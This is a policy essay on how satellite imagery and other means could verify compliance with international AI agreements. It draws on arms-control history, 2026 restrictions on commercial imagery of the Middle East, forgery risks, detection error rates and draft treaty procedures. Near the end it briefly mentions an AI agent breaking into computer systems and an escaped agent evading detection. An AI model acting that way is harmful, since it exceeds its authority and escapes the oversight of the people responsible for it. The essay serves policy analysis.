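In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. In both, each side agreed to use its national technical means in line with international law, not to interfere with the other's, and not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded them. Garwin and Sagdeev credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent for accepting national technical means and protecting them from interference.

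The ban on concealment made an exception for each side's existing construction practices. A shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so, but a new canopy over a missile silo would have been a violation. In an AI agreement, the same exception would allow data centres to have ordinary roofs and Chinese operators to keep putting substations inside buildings, as they often do. Negotiators who wanted inspectors to count chillers in satellite images would have to require operators to leave the chillers uncovered.

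The bargain worked well for silos because they are fixed, take a long time to build and have no civilian use. The interim agreement also limited launchers rather than missiles, so analysts could count silos without knowing how many missiles were in storage. Even the early American satellites were good enough to count silos. The resolution of the Corona satellites improved from 12 metres to 1.5 metres by the time the programme ended in 1972 (Pabian, 2015, *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*).

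Soviet factories for nuclear material were much harder to assess. Pabian quotes a CIA journal article that calls the Soviet nuclear programme "an exceptionally hard target" because of Soviet deception and the lack of reliable sources on the ground. A data centre is as easy to photograph as a silo, but as with those factories, the important activity is indoors.

The United States and the Soviet Union kept their images secret, because a sharp image shows an adversary how good the camera is and therefore how small an object has to be to escape notice. The United States did not publicly acknowledge its photographic satellites until 1978. Secrecy did little harm to the treaties, because each side had its own satellites and needed to convince only the other. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the two sides discussed ambiguous cases in a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission.

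Secret images are less useful when a government has to persuade others. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented satellite images of Iraqi sites to the UN Security Council and said they showed chemical weapons activity. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of such weapons. The images were real but had been misinterpreted, and a state accused of hiding a data centre would probably cite this error.

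New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, contained similar promises about interference and concealment. It expired in February 2026. China was not a party to it, so an AI agreement that relied on national technical means would need its own promises.

### Shared images under Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, dealt with secrecy by letting its members share images. They flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory with sensors that all of them had approved. Officials from the observed state travelled on board and could obtain a copy of the images, and any other member could buy one. The treaty allowed optical images with a resolution no finer than 30 cm, which would be roughly enough to count the fans on a chiller.

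A country without satellites could therefore have the same evidence as the United States. The observed state would also have found it hard to claim that the images were fake, since its own officials had inspected the camera and watched the flight. But the observed state knew about each flight in advance, which would give it enough time to switch off some machines, though not to remove a data centre.

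The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, after accusing Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Russia left in December 2021. The treaty still applies to the remaining members, but they can no longer use it to fly over either country. China never joined. An AI agreement could use similar observation flights over declared sites, though only as long as the parties kept allowing them.

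### How the nuclear agency uses images

The IAEA set up its own satellite imagery unit in 2001. According to Pabian, its analysts use commercial images to plan inspections, check states' declarations and look for undeclared activities. Many states have to describe the buildings on their nuclear sites, and an analyst can compare those descriptions with an image. If the image shows a building the state did not describe, inspectors can ask about it on their next visit.

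Images matter more where inspectors cannot go, but there is also less evidence there to check them against. Ulrich and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2018 report on North Korea drew on satellite images and other open sources. The agency had no inspectors in the country at the time.

The IAEA also accepts information from governments, as it did over Natanz, but an accused state can attack such information more easily. In February 1993 the agency's director showed its board American satellite images of Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, as evidence that the country had hidden nuclear waste. North Korea objected to the use of a hostile country's intelligence, and the next month it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

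Buying images avoids part of this objection, because the agency chooses the place and date and can keep the supplier's original file. An AI agency could afford to do the same for declared sites. Monthly images of 500 sites at $1,000 per image would cost $6 million a year. But the AI agency would still depend on companies that need a licence from their own governments.

### The law on looking from space

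A state has no general right to refuse to be photographed from orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 lets all states use space. It also makes each state responsible for what its companies do there, which is one reason governments license satellite operators. No binding treaty deals specifically with remote sensing, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Legal Considerations For Data Processing From Outer Space Through Remote Sensing* (2025).

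The closest thing to an international rule on photographing other states from space is a set of UN principles adopted in 1986 after eighteen years of drafting. Some governments wanted a right to refuse consent, partly for military reasons, while others argued that this would contradict the Outer Space Treaty. Under the compromise, consent is not required, but a photographed state should have access to the images of its territory without discrimination and at a reasonable cost.

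A state accused of hiding a data centre would find this very useful but probably could not rely on it. The principles are not binding, and they define remote sensing as observation for managing natural resources, land use and the environment. Neither checking compliance with an AI agreement nor military reconnaissance clearly fits that definition. Negotiators could solve both problems by writing a right of access into the AI agreement.

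American law already requires licensed satellite companies to make "unenhanced data" about a country's territory available to that country's government, according to Mayer Brown. Unenhanced data is the original data with basic corrections, without an analyst's conclusions. If the US government based an accusation on an American company's image, the accused government could ask for the data and have its own analysts examine it.

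The same licences allow the US government to order a company to withhold images for national security reasons, a power known as "shutter control". The government has never formally used it, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could take sharp images of the country. A 2020 update to the rules requires restrictions to cover the smallest area and last the shortest time necessary.

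### What companies withheld during the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Commercial images were plentiful at first. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* reports that Planet Labs, an American company with about 200 imaging satellites, sent journalists pictures of the damage the day after the attacks began. Images also helped reporters show that the United States had probably carried out a strike on an Iranian school that killed 175 people. The Pentagon had initially disputed this.

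The restrictions began within a week.

| Date in 2026 | Source of images | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Planet | Four-day delay over the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones |
| 11 March | Planet | Fourteen-day delay, extended to all of Iran |
| March | Vantor | Limits on who could order new images or buy old ones |
| 28 March | European Union, Sentinel | 24-hour delay over the eastern Mediterranean, Gaza and parts of Israel and the West Bank |
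| 4 April | Planet | Indefinite hold on images taken since about 8 March |
| 15 July | European Union, Sentinel | 24-hour delay over the Gulf of Oman |

In March, The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* reported that both American companies, Planet and Vantor (formerly Maxar), said no government had ordered the restrictions. In April, TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* reported that Planet had told customers the US government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold images of the region voluntarily. Planet would withhold them until the conflict ended, but release some case by case. Vantor said it had received no explicit request. Without issuing an order, the government had achieved much of what it could have through shutter control.

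Planet said it withheld the images to stop Iran from using them to attack American and allied forces. This explains a short delay better than an indefinite hold. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay solves the targeting problem, and he suspected that embarrassment was a more likely motive for withholding the images longer. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used American companies' images. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy non-profit, said in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that this appeared to be the first time a company had withheld images of such a large region.

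SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet had restored its Middle East images. The restoration must have been partial or short-lived, because two later articles describe restrictions in November. Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) cited a New York Times report that restrictions now covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) described Planet's restrictions as still in force on 30 November.

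European images were not a complete substitute, because some were released late without any announcement from the EU. Williams (2026), in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, discovered the delay in October by examining when images became available. It had already been in place for weeks when the co-founder of the French firm Kayrros said in May that Copernicus, the EU programme that runs the Sentinel satellites, had continued without any restriction (Antena 3, *UE întârzie, la cererea SUA, publicarea imaginilor din Golful Oman*, 2026).

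The Council of the European Union (2026) publicly ordered the July delay, which covered part of the Gulf of Oman, after an American request in May. According to The Straits Times' *EU grants US request to delay release of satellite images over Gulf*, the Council wanted to prevent others from using the images to threaten the EU or its allies. Two weeks later the EU removed the decision from the public record but left the delay in place, Williams reports. In November the EU was still defending its restrictions in the region as protection against possible threats to European interests (Noovo Info's *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026)).

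A 24-hour delay in releasing images would make no difference to anyone tracking the construction of a data centre, and even a 14-day delay would rarely matter. An indefinite hold is more serious, and Planet's covered the Gulf states, including the United Arab Emirates, where Khazna is building data centres. Analysts could still follow the work with Sentinel-2, but its images are too coarse to identify the equipment. The hold applied to the whole region, and there is no sign that anyone wanted to hide a data centre.

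Using several companies therefore protects a verifier only if the companies answer to different governments. Planet and Vantor are both American, and the EU also restricted its images at Washington's request. Chinese companies would be less likely to comply with such requests, but they face other pressures. In May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images to Iran.

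### Fakes and honest mistakes

The war also provided an example of how people can come to accept an adversary's images. Iran published satellite images that it said showed more than a hundred successful strikes on military sites used by the United States and its partners. According to CJR, Washington Post reporters compared them with older, sharp images from Planet and newer, coarser ones from Copernicus, and Iran's images appeared to be genuine. With the help of Iran's images, the reporters counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged.

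They also searched Planet's older images separately and found ten damaged structures that Iran's images did not show. Authentic images can still be incomplete, so a government accusing a rival of hiding a data centre could present only the image that looked suspicious and leave out others that explained it.

Scientific American warns that people can use AI to alter real satellite images or invent new ones. Analysts can check some details against the time and place on the file. The height of an object, for example, should match its shadow:

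Height = shadow length × tan(sun's elevation)

If somebody has added a row of chillers to a satellite image, the chillers' shadows may have the wrong length or direction for the sun's position. On level ground, a 20-metre building casts a 20-metre shadow when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon and a 35-metre shadow when it is at 30 degrees. Checking shadows catches careless forgeries, but a skilled forger would calculate them correctly.

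A digital signature gives better protection against later changes. The satellite operator uses a secret key to produce a code from the image file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file has not changed since. Even cropping the image or adjusting its colours makes the signature invalid, so verifiers would need to keep the original. The signature cannot prove that the operator was honest. If a company signs images after they reach the ground, an employee could alter one before it is signed. Signing images on board the satellite would make this harder.

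Signatures on images don't help if the scene is fake. Russia has painted silhouettes of bombers on runways, and both Russia and Ukraine have used inflatable or wooden tanks. A state could similarly make a data centre look larger than it is, perhaps by installing unused chillers, though it would usually be more tempted to hide capacity.

Honest mistakes may be a greater danger than forgery. Pabian describes a suspected uranium enrichment plant in Syria that was actually a cotton textile plant, and a round concrete foundation in Iran that looked like the start of a reactor but belonged to a hotel. A "mystery complex" in China turned out to be a group of commercial factories.

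Software can make such errors harder to challenge. Ulrich and colleagues note that people have less confidence in automated analysis when they do not understand how the algorithm reached its result or how widely it applies. If a program flags a building as a data centre, the owner can respond to the claim that it has 40 chillers, each with 24 fans, by counting them, but has no way to respond to a model's score of 0.97. Verifiers would do better to use software to find candidate sites and then have people explain the evidence.

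If verifiers published their method, others could repeat the analysis, but a cheating state would also learn what to disguise. Verifiers could publish how they estimate power from cooling equipment, so that independent analysts could check the estimate, and keep secret how they choose where to search. Independent analysts are most useful if they work separately and see the image before learning what others have concluded.

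Outside analysts have their own weaknesses. Ulrich and colleagues say that non-governmental groups often have little money, and that licence terms can prevent them from publishing the images they buy. Groups also get more attention for announcing a dramatic discovery than for reporting that a site is only a textile plant, which gives them some incentive to be less careful.

### What states without satellites would need

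Most parties to a broad AI agreement would have no reconnaissance satellites. If the United States accused China of building an undeclared data centre, a country such as Kenya or Chile would need a way to assess the claim without simply choosing whom to believe.

To check satellite images supplied by another party, a state would need the original files, the time each image was taken, the satellite's position and a record of any processing. It would also need earlier images of the same place, to see whether a building was new, and the right to order another image from a supplier of its choice. To make use of any of this, it would need trained analysts, whom small states could share through a regional office or the agreement's own agency.

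Access to someone else's images can disappear quickly. In 2025, when President Trump paused aid to Ukraine and intelligence sharing with it, the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images the US government had bought. Planet's hold in April 2026 also applied to images the company had taken almost four weeks earlier. An agency that regularly downloaded images, under a contract that let it keep them, would at least have its own archive if a supplier stopped selling.

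Some countries are buying satellites instead. Planet is building them for Japan, Germany and Sweden and will hand over control once they are in orbit, according to Asianet Newsable's *Planet Labs CEO Says Geopolitical Shifts, AI Are Reshaping Space Business*. This gives a government its own source of images, but it is expensive for a country that only wants to check an occasional accusation.

Sharing a satellite would cost each country less than owning one. France proposed an international satellite monitoring agency at the UN in 1978, but the UN never created one. Common Space, a non-profit, wants to operate a satellite for journalists and humanitarian groups, and is looking for a host country outside American control. It has not yet raised the money. A satellite owned by the parties to an AI agreement would also need a host country, and the parties would have to agree on who could order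 images and whether anyone could block them.

Even with shared images, governments would probably keep the final decision on compliance. Ulrich and colleagues distinguish monitoring (gathering information) from verification (judging whether a state has complied), and argue that only the parties can make that judgement. An agency could therefore report that a building had enough cooling for 80 MW and was not on any register, and the parties would decide whether this was a violation.

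States would have more reason to trust such a report if they had already seen the agency get other cases right. One way to show them would be a blind test on declared sites, with analysts from several countries. The test would also show whether analysts from rival countries reached different answers from the same image.

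## How satellite evidence would work within an agreement

Under an AI agreement, an analyst's estimate of what is at a site would be only a first step. The parties would also need to agree on what an image can prove, who has to respond to it, and what may happen next. How much images can help depends on which of the five kinds of rule the parties have adopted.

### Matching the evidence to the rule

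| Rule | What satellites alone could establish | What they could only flag | What needs access or other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of data centres | That a listed site exists and is roughly the declared size | A large unlisted building with the right machinery | The number and type of chips, and most small sites |
| Limit on construction | That building work has started, and where | The purpose of a building before its cooling equipment arrives | Changes inside an existing building |
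| Cap on computing capacity | Power several times above the cap | Power anywhere near the cap | The number and type of chips |
| Ban or pause on training | Probably the shutdown of a whole large site, given enough clear nights | Activity at a site that should be idle | What the chips are computing |
| Limit on chip production | Construction of a new fab | An extension, or a bridge between two fabs | Which chips a fab makes, and how many |

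Satellite images leave gaps even for registration and construction limits, which they suit best. If an owner turned an old warehouse into a data centre, the images would show no land clearing or new building frame, only the cooling and electrical equipment installed at the end.

Negotiators could make satellites more useful by writing rules about things that are visible from above. For example, a cap on capacity could also require each operator to declare how many chillers or cooling towers a site has and to supply the manufacturer's data sheets. Analysts could then count the units, which is much more reliable than estimating their cooling capacity, but this would not stop an operator from swapping old chips for more efficient ones. A pause on training could require operators to shut down whole sites and not just particular jobs, but that would cut off everybody who uses the models running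 there.

### What the published proposals add to images

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Five of them are the papers by Wasil and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin School. All five include satellite surveillance, on-site inspectors, challenge inspections (visits to a suspect site that one party may demand at short notice), a register of chip locations, and protection for whistleblowers.

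The proposals differ in how much weight they give satellite images. Wasil and colleagues list remote sensing first among ten methods, and hope that combining several imperfect methods will cover the weaknesses of each. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* ranks satellite images low because it requires each of its six main layers of verification, when fully built, to be able to verify compliance without the others. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's list, Harack and colleagues combine satellites with aerial surveillance, power monitoring, interviews and fab inspections, but the list does not show how much weight they give each method.

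Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, which is impossible from satellite images. Scher and Thiergart propose sending them to do this and to install cameras, so that nobody could remove chips unseen. They think this could start immediately if governments allowed access. For the future, they suggest an alternative in which chips report their own location. Each chip would exchange messages with servers in known places, and the reply times would show the maximum distance between the chip and each server. An owner who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the replies, so the method needs better security than current chips have.

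A register would give analysts the information they most lack when estimating computing capacity. Scher and colleagues propose giving each party 120 days to list every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, with its location, the type and number of its chips, and serial numbers where they exist. Parties would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. An analyst could then check whether the entry fits the building. If the register listed 50,000 B200 chips at a site, their IT power would be about 105 MW. Cooling equipment for 300 MW would need an explanation, but equipment for 115 MW would not, because the difference is well within the error of the estimate. The owner could therefore leave a few thousand chips off the list with little risk of detection by satellite.

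Sensors inside the data centre would help show what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes two kinds that engineers could add to existing machines: taps that copy the data passing between chips, and meters that record physical quantities such as power. Verifiers would use the meter readings to work out how much computing the site had done and compare that with the operator's log of jobs. They would also rerun a sample of the jobs to check that the log was accurate.

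The accounting would have to be very precise at a large site. A site with 100 MW of IT power, filled with H100s running at half their peak rate, would perform about 1.8 × 10^26 operations in a month. The draft treaty's limit on a training run, 10^24 operations, is less than 0.6 per cent of that. An operator could therefore hide a prohibited run within a 1 per cent margin of error, and power meters alone are unlikely to be more accurate than that.

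Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between chips instead. With current methods, chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. An agreement might allow an operator groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and only slow links to the outside. The groups could serve users efficiently but would be poorly suited to working together on a large training run. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code, though better methods of distributed training would weaken the restriction.

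Most of this technology is not ready. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, states could probably get round the on-chip and off-chip methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblowing needs no new equipment, but it depends on people willing to take the risk. Scher and colleagues point out that nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects informants from their own government. Their draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent reporting, offer asylum to informants and their families, and treat retaliation as a violation in itself. A government already hiding a data centre might ignore those promises. It might also stop employees from contacting anyone, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews.

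### From 16 chips to 10,000

The proposals set very different limits. The table adds three proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten also compare: Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2025) and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* state some limits in operations per second, which are converted here to numbers of H100s at the chip's sixteen-bit rate of about 10^15 operations per second.

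| Proposal | Training run that needs a licence or monitoring | Prohibited training run | Capacity that needs a licence or monitoring | Prohibited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 | 16 H100-equivalents | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None | 10^25 | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 | 10^27 | About 100 | About 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 | About 1,000 | About 100,000 |

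If satellites can find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, a figure from a single small test, they could help enforce the two limits in the last column but none of those in the column before it. The gap is widest in the draft treaty, where monitoring starts at a cluster 625 times smaller than the smallest one satellites are likely to find.

Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method would be for international verification at different cluster sizes. They rate satellites and power monitoring as useful only for clusters much larger than the threshold.

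| Method | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | No | No |
| Power monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | No | No | No |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |
| Supply-chain records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
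| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |

These are judgements, not test results, and some look generous. Inspectors still need to know which building to visit, and whistleblower reports depend on someone coming forward. The draft's timetable is also less settled than its 120-day deadline suggests. In an appendix, verifiers are expected to register clusters above 10,000 on the first day and those above 100 by day 100, but they have until the second year to register those between 16 and 100. Perhaps the 120-day deadline is meant for owners who report honestly, and the longer period allows time to find those who don't.

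The gap would probably widen. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability to a third each year:

Computing needed after *t* years = computing needed today ÷ 3^t

At that rate, a system that takes 100,000 H100-equivalents to train today would take about 11,000 in two years, 1,200 in four, and fewer than 16 in eight. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own. More efficient chips would widen the gap further.

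The draft's answer is to restrict research into better training algorithms, more efficient chips, and methods for spreading a training run over many small sites. Verifiers would interview researchers and track where they work, which may be feasible for the roughly 5,000 at the leading companies. Satellites could not help with this. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much such bans would slow the decline.

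Controls on the supply of chips are a better answer to the problem of scale because they do not depend on finding buildings. If verifiers can follow every new chip to a monitored site, these controls work equally well whether a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips or 100.

Supply controls cover only chips made after the controls begin. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and even 100,000 would fill ten sites of 10,000 chips each. Chips usually wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so a hidden stock would shrink if it weren't replenished. But if algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a chip that survived for five years could do the work of 243 chips at the start. Supply controls therefore have to begin early, and they work much better if something also slows algorithmic progress.

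### A 100 MW cap, from image to finding

Suppose an agreement caps IT power at 100 MW per site, and a party has declared a site at 95 MW. An analyst counts the cooling equipment in a routine image and estimates 140 MW.

About 80 per cent of Epoch AI's estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If errors are as likely to be too high as too low, about 10 per cent of estimates are too high by more than that factor. The site's estimate is 140 and the limit is 100, so the site complies only if the estimate is too high by at least a factor of 1.4. With no other information about the site, there is therefore about a 10 per cent chance that it complies.

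What verifiers should conclude from an estimate depends heavily on what else they know about the site. Suppose they thought beforehand that there was a 90 per cent chance the site was exactly at the cap and a 10 per cent chance it was at 140 MW. If the errors follow a bell curve on a scale of ratios, an estimate of 140 MW is only 2.3 times as likely from a site at 140 MW as from one at the cap. The estimate would therefore lower the chance that the site complies from 90 per cent to about 80. A government that trusted the party and one that did not could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same image.

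The cheapest next step is to order a sharper image and look through archived ones. The analysts can then check whether they have mistaken one kind of cooling for another, whether the cooling machines also serve the building next door, and when each row of them arrived. Repeating the count on another day would not help much, because any error in the cooling model would repeat too. A different method would help more because its errors could be independent. If an estimate based on the substation also came to 140 MW of IT power, with an independent error of the same size, the chance of compliance would fall from 10 per cent to less than 4, still assuming no prior information.

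Under the draft treaty, an accused party asked for an explanation has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to clarify it. Scher and colleagues model this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for clarification. Extra cooling equipment could have an innocent explanation, such as spare chillers or cooling bought early for an extension that was never built. Data sheets, purchase orders and the electricity contract could support either explanation, and verifiers could compare them with the dates of the images.

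If the explanation is unconvincing, the other side can ask to visit the site, which is called a challenge inspection. Under the full draft treaty, declared sites would rarely need one because inspectors, cameras and power meters would already be there. A lighter agreement that only capped capacity would depend on these inspections.

The draft gives the host country 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. A day is probably too short to hide a 40-megawatt violation, because that much power would supply about 19,000 B200 chips, which fill some 270 racks.

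The weak point is getting permission for a challenge inspection. This needs the consensus of the draft's Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, with no exception for suspect sites in a member's own territory. Either country could therefore block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it, and the requesting and inspected states cannot vote. Even so, no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so an easier procedure does not guarantee that states will use it.

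Once inside the site, inspectors would count the racks and add up their rated power. Reading the electricity meter would not be enough, because a site with 140 MW of computing equipment could easily be drawing only 95 MW that day.

Suppose the racks add up to 96 MW, and the hall has empty floor space and working chillers for another 44 MW. Whether the site violates its cap depends on how the agreement defines the cap. If the cap applies to installed computing equipment, the site complies, though its owner could breach the cap within weeks of receiving more chips. If the cap applies to cooling capacity, the site is already in breach, even without more chips. Negotiators would do well to settle the definition before the first dispute.

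The whole procedure might take two or three weeks. That is fast enough for a cap on capacity, since the owner needs months to install so much equipment. It would be too slow for a limit on training, because a hundred megawatts of H100s could reach 10^24 operations in about four hours.

### False accusations and missed violations

The parties to an agreement would have to choose how high an estimate must be to trigger a query. A higher trigger level reduces false queries but lets more violations go unqueried. The next table compares trigger levels under the 100 MW cap, using the same bell-shaped errors. It assumes that every compliant site is exactly at the cap, which is the worst case for false queries.

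| Estimate that triggers a query | Compliant sites queried, per 100 | Sites at 140 MW caught | Sites at 200 MW caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 MW | 24 | 72% | 97% |
| 140 MW | 10 | 50% | 91% |
| 160 MW | 4 | 31% | 80% |
| 200 MW | Fewer than 1 | 9% | 50% |

No trigger works well for detecting a site that is 40 per cent over the limit. With a trigger of 140 MW, verifiers would miss half of those sites and still wrongly flag one compliant site in ten. Real results would probably be worse at the extremes, because misidentifying equipment can produce larger errors than a bell curve predicts.

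The owner of a declared site can usually resolve a query by sending some documents. An inspection is a greater burden, since foreign officials enter a building containing commercial and perhaps military secrets, and the host may demand a visit in return. The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. In the earlier example of a search for undeclared sites, two independent tests left 28 suspect buildings, which would take about 17 months to inspect at that rate. Two tests that shared half their mistakes left 518, which would take 26 years.

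A false accusation does far more harm when it leads to a severe response. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let the council demand more monitoring, require a party to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Those decisions need consensus, so an accused member could block them. But the draft also lets any party act alone on "credible evidence" that another is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. As a last resort, that party could sabotage or bomb a data centre, and the council would review the action afterwards.

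A simple rule shows why the same image could justify one response but not another. Let *F* be the cost of acting against a compliant site and *M* the cost of failing to act against a violation. Acting is worthwhile if:

Probability of a violation > F ÷ (F + M)

If a missed violation is nine times as bad as an unnecessary inspection, verifiers should inspect whenever the probability of a violation is above 10 per cent. If bombing a compliant data centre is 19 times as bad as missing a violation, nobody should bomb one when that probability is below 95 per cent. An estimate of 140 MW, which suggests at most a 90 per cent chance of a violation, would justify an inspection but not an attack.

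Governments will disagree about *M*. Scher and colleagues fear that superintelligence would kill everyone, so for them a missed violation could be catastrophic and almost any suspicion is worth pursuing. A government that sees AI mainly as an economic asset would set *M* far lower. *M* also depends on the kind of violation. Missing an undeclared 40 MW site, which could be used for anything, would be worse than missing an extra 40 MW that makes a known site somewhat larger.

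### Where diplomacy stands

No government is publicly negotiating a text like these. The closest is a dialogue that the United States and China announced after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, it was part of an eight-point consensus and includes regular discussion of AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Americans call it the Super Intelligence Dialogue.

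The planned US-China channel for AI incidents is meant for emergencies. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that it would be used if, for example, an AI agent broke into computer systems in either country. Both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. Experts told VOA they did not expect the two sides to discuss comprehensive AI governance. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that was possible given the two countries' relationship.

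The Chinese and US governments describe the purpose of their AI dialogue a little differently. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance, in which Beijing wants the UN to have a central role. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has spoken of specific dangers, including uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

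An exchange was due in November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). He also said Trump and Xi's planned meeting in Shenzhen, around a regional summit on 18 and 19 November, would advance the dialogue (HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026)).

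The topics that either side has made public include neither verification nor any limit that would need verifying. An incident channel relies on each government to report its own accidents, and satellites could not check those reports because an escaped AI agent leaves nothing to photograph.

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments build confidence before agreeing to limits. Countries would first voluntarily disclose how many data centres they have above an agreed size, and only later consider a cap. If talks ever got as far as disclosure, the United States and China could compare each other's figures with satellite images, which they can already take without asking permission.
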